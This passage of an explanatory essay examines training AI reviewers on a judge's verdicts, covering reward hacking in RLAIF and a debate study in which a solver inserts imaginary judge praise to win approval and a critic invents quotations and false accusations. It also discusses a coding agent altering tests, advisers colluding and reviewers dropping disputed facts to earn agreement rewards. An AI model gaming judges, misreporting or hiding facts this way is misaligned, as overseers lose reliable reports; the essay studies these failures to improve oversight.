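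The manager also needs access to the sources, if only to check a few points. Full access can be overwhelming. Reviewing Fujitsu's 200,000 faults at a minute each would have taken one person over a year and a half of full-time work. AI reviewers could do it much faster, so a log's size doesn't justify withholding it from them. But they would also be selecting what to report, so the manager should at least ask what they searched for and how many entries they read.

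These rules do little if both reviewers would rather say nothing, because both of their separate drafts would omit the kidney tests and neither reviewer would write a dissent note. The hospital would need a third reviewer with nothing to gain from silence, or a way to test the first two. It could give them an old software change whose trial had a serious gap that the hospital already knows about, and see whether they include the gap on their page.

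## What happens when advisers are trained on the judge's verdict

A hospital might test two AI reviewers on an old software change and find that they report its faults well. That result may no longer hold if their developer then trains them further, using a judge's verdicts as rewards. This training makes a model do more of whatever earned the judge's approval, including anything that fooled the judge.

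Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It is called judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge. The judge is increasingly another AI model, and training on its feedback is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

A simple example shows how a good judge can fail. Suppose a model does honest work in 99 answers out of 100 and bluffs in the other one. The honest work is right 60% of the time, and the judge always knows whether it is. Bluffs are always wrong, but the judge approves 90% of them. Each round of training changes how common honest work and bluffing are, in proportion to how often the judge approves each.

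| Rounds of training | Answers that are bluffs | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 37% | 71% | 38% |
| 20 | 97% | 89% | 2% |

Before training, this judge gave the correct verdict on more than 99% of answers, so it would have passed almost any test. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model was improving. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure in models trained on their own verdicts.

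### Adding a critic to the training

Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training debaters to win could make their judge more accurate. Researchers at Google DeepMind then asked whether debate could stop a model from hacking its judge during training.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solves competition-style maths problems. The same model, with a different prompt, criticises each solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the criticism and judges whether the final answer is correct. The judge gives eight separate verdicts, and if six favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The judge doesn't change during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own,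 and the solver started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

During training, the researchers used the correct answers to reward only one comparison model, whose accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers.

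The two peaks differ by only about two percentage points, and the statistics overstate the certainty of that difference because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The researchers care more that accuracy lasted, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. This slower training may explain some of the stability, but it is less obvious why it would also have raised the peak.

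Without a critic, the solver learned to add remarks to its solutions that imitated the judge or an approving critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers included such remarks. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it later in the afternoon. The solver's text included imaginary praise from the judge and the phrase "Easy win", and the judge accepted the solution. The judge's explanation had letter 9 typed last, which contradicted the solution.

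A trick like this generalises easily because it works on almost any problem, while a piece of mathematics may help with only a few. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap grew far less for the model rewarded by the judge, which suggests that learning to please a judge generalises more easily than learning to do maths.

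The damage may also go beyond wrong answers. The researchers give the example of a coding agent that earns a reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. If that happens often enough, the agent may learn that it can ignore what its users want whenever doing so earns a reward.

### The critic learns tricks too

The critic often did what the researchers hoped. In one case it pointed out that no positive numbers could produce the minimum the solver had claimed, and the judge rejected the solution. But it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, write in capital letters and insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer messages and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This restored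 the balance between critic and solver, but critiques this short may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. A critic prompted simply to attack ended up behaving the same way. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, the rewards overrode that instruction too, and the solver's accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level.

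The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. The critic then regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Software that checks quotations would catch the invented ones. Letting the solver reply helped, and brought its accuracy almost up to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made little difference, but they hadn't trained their critics to win.

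A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, was less encouraging. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled a weaker judge with baseless criticism. The DeepMind researchers say a key difference between the two studies is that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

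It also isn't clear how much the critic needs to learn. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But Gould and colleagues, who selected the best of several attempts as an easier substitute for training, found that criticism helped and that improving the critic added little.

The DeepMind researchers can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. But a hospital manager who hires reviewer B needs B's criticism to be reliable. The study supports using debate to train reviewer A, but a reviewer B trained like this critic could be a poor adviser. The evidence for A is also limited to maths problems with clear answers, where a judge can recognise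 a sound argument more easily than in a dispute about values or research quality.

### A mistake that a debater can reach

Theoretical results on training are more encouraging. Li and colleagues show that under their protocol, training debaters to win as often as possible leads them to play honestly on all but a small fraction of questions. But the protocol takes people's judgments of the smallest claims as given, so it can't correct a judgment that is reliably wrong.

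If a judge is wrong about 1% of small claims, and a long argument contains 1,000 of them, the judge will get about ten wrong. A debater who has learned to recognize such claims only has to steer the debate to one of them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, similarly argue that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. The outcome then depends on the judge's accuracy on the claims a debater can steer the debate to, which may be much lower than its average accuracy.

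Practice can depart from theory even when the game is designed carefully. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models to play the prover–estimator game with rewards that closely followed the theory, but they still report misaligned incentives.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 1% of claims, the majority is wrong on about 0.03%, so the 1,000 claims would probably contain no such mistake. But AI judges make many of the same mistakes, and in *SLMJury* (2026) the best of ten three-judge juries was hardly more accurate than the best single judge. DeepMind averaged eight verdicts per solution from one model, and the solver still hacked that model.

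Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas without any training. When most of a panel held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and increasing the panel from three to seven judges didn't reliably help. They didn't try voting with a mixed panel, which seems most likely to help. Even a mixed panel might not help for long during training, because advisers would be rewarded for whatever fools most of its members.

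### Rewarding advisers for agreement

Nobody appears to have trained advisers to write an agreed account. The collaborative protocols tested so far relied on prompts, so the effects of training can only be inferred. The closest experiments reward a model for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts.

Rewarding a model based on its own outputs often works at first. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes how reasoning improves and then collapses, with the reward reaching its maximum while accuracy falls. In many cases the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem, which makes its answers agree with each other. The result also seems to depend on the model's earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rewards could work for models with extensive earlier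 training in the subject. Models without it reached high rewards quickly but learned little that helped with new problems.

*JURY-RL* (2026) explains why a collapse onto one answer is hard to reverse. Many training methods score each answer relative to the others in its group. If a share *v* of the answers match the majority, each of those scores √((1 − *v*)/*v*) and each dissenting answer scores −√(*v*/(1 − *v*)). When 60% agree, the scores are about +0.8 and −1.2. When 99% agree, they are about +0.1 and −9.9. The penalty for dissent is therefore largest when only one answer differs from the rest, even if that answer is the only correct one.

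Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model discuss maths problems, then trained the model towards the majority's answers. For one Llama model, the group's accuracy on a standard test rose from 32.8% to 45.9%, and to 59.7% with a method that compared the majority's reasoning with the minority's. However, the researchers recorded the majority answers before training on them, a precaution other developers could adopt, so the copies couldn't get more reward by drifting towards a new shared answer.

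*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers in training. It looks at whether the errors introduced by voting are similar across many questions, because similar errors keep pushing the model in the same direction, whereas scattered ones can cancel out.

Advisers who write an agreed account would probably share an error of this kind, because leaving out disputed facts makes almost any page easier to sign. Suppose the two reviewers earn a reward only if both sign the whole page. It has four uncontroversial sentences, each with a 98% chance that both accept it, and a fifth about missing kidney tests with a 50% chance. They would sign the full page 46% of the time, but 92% of the time without the fifth sentence. Training would therefore teach them to drop that sentence or replace it with something vaguer, even if neither wanted to mislead the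 manager.

### Rewarding accuracy or a neutral tone

Developers could instead reward both reviewers when the judge reaches the right verdict. Neither would then gain from hiding a relevant fact or disputing a true one. This seems the best reward, but it requires cases with known answers, and a developer with enough of those could train the solver on them directly. The reviewers would have to learn from old cases and apply what they learned to new ones.

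Advisers might also learn to make the judge unnecessary. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a small critic trained on whether the model it advised succeeded. On one set of questions, its advice raised that model's success rate by 25 percentage points, and it also helped larger models that it hadn't advised in training. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic could learn to write the whole solution for the other model to copy, and a manager with such an adviser would no longer be overseeing it.

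Teaching a critic to convince a judge of the truth may be difficult. When the DeepMind researchers rewarded a critic for reaching correct verdicts itself, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

A reward for neutral tone would be easier to set up, since it doesn't need correct answers. It might reduce the slanted wording that Giannouris and colleagues measured in AI summaries. But "the program may cause an overdose" sounds more alarming than "the program may produce some variation in dose", and a tone score could favour the second sentence even if the first is accurate. The score also wouldn't drop if a briefing left out a fact. If another model scores the tone, the reviewers can learn to exploit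 that model's mistakes too.

### If the advisers stop competing

The DeepMind researchers point out that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying their hardest to win. Models that already shared a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers assume that the models aren't misaligned enough to do this when training begins, and they use the scoring to discourage cooperation from then on. The two models' rewards add up to one (before any penalty for length), so a critic that ignores a mistake loses reward to its opponent.

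Under a reward for agreement, by contrast, a reviewer who objected to a mistake would put both rewards at risk.

Developers could test whether reviewers have stopped raising real objections by having specialists check a few hundred cases that never affect the rewards. If reviewers sign more pages over time but the specialists find as many omissions as before, the training has taught reviewers to agree without making the pages more complete.
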